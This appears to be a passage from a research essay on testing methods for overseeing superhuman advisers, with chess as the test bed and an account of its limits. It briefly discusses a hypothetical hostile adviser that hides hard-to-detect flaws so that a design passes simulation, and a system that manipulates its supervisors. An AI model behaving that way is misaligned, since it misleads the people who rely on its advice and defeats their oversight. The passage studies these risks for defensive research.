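Suppose a strong model advises a small company to close its most profitable shop, and a model of human managers puts the chance that a manager would choose this at 1%. The advice may reflect a real danger, or it may be wrong. In chess, researchers can play out the engine's move and the likely human move hundreds of times from the same position, but the company can try only one option, and its results will depend on many other things.

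Trials with many companies could show whether a general kind of advice works, but they would take years and might not settle this case. Asking people to rate the advice is faster, but the method is supposed to look beyond people's judgement. The ChatGPT results of Burns and colleagues show the difficulty. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and even a student that recovered all of it could share every mistake made by the people whose preferences served as the "correct" answers.

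The lack of an independent check on an AI system's answers matters even more in a collection of its disagreements with people than in ordinary use, because errors are more common among strange answers. In chess, a second search can remove many of these errors, but nothing comparable exists for most advice.

Free text also makes it hard to tell whether two answers disagree, because answers with different wording can make the same recommendation, and a single added condition can reverse one. Researchers could offer a fixed list of options, but the strong model's best idea may not be on it. Crosscoders can compare two language models' activations without a list, but they do not show which model's answer is better.

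Disagreements could still help people decide which advice to examine first. Some practical tasks can also be partly checked, for example with tests for computer code or a physics simulation for a bridge design. Miller and colleagues point out that a hostile adviser could look for a flaw in the bridge design that is hard to detect. Passing the simulation would then give people false confidence in the design.

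### Is chess too clean a test bed?

Chess makes these experiments cheap and their results measurable. Superhuman engines are free, some have networks that anyone can inspect, and players of every strength have left records of their moves. Researchers can let beginners supervise a system and have masters or engines grade the results. They can therefore test a method on people who cannot judge the answers before using it on problems where nobody can judge them.

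Chess leaves out much of what makes oversight difficult, because both players can see the whole board. People may miss the consequences of a position, but they can often find them by calculating further. Christiano raises a similar doubt, that board games may not contain enough hidden structure for a system to know interesting facts its supervisors cannot see.

An ordinary engine is also not rewarded for persuading people, so it has no incentive to give false explanations. A test of deception needs an added adviser, such as the hostile one Miller and colleagues propose. They admit that this test would not prepare people for a system that could manipulate its supervisors into acting against their own interests. They also worry that developers who outwit a chess adviser may become overconfident.

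Chess is therefore more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a reporter trained by club players repeats their mistakes about trapped knights, researchers have little reason to trust the same training with a research plan. If the reporter answers correctly, the next tests should remove some of chess's advantages. Miller and colleagues suggest games with chance or hidden information. Researchers could also withhold the engine's evaluations until the end of the experiment, so that nobody can adjust the method to fit them.
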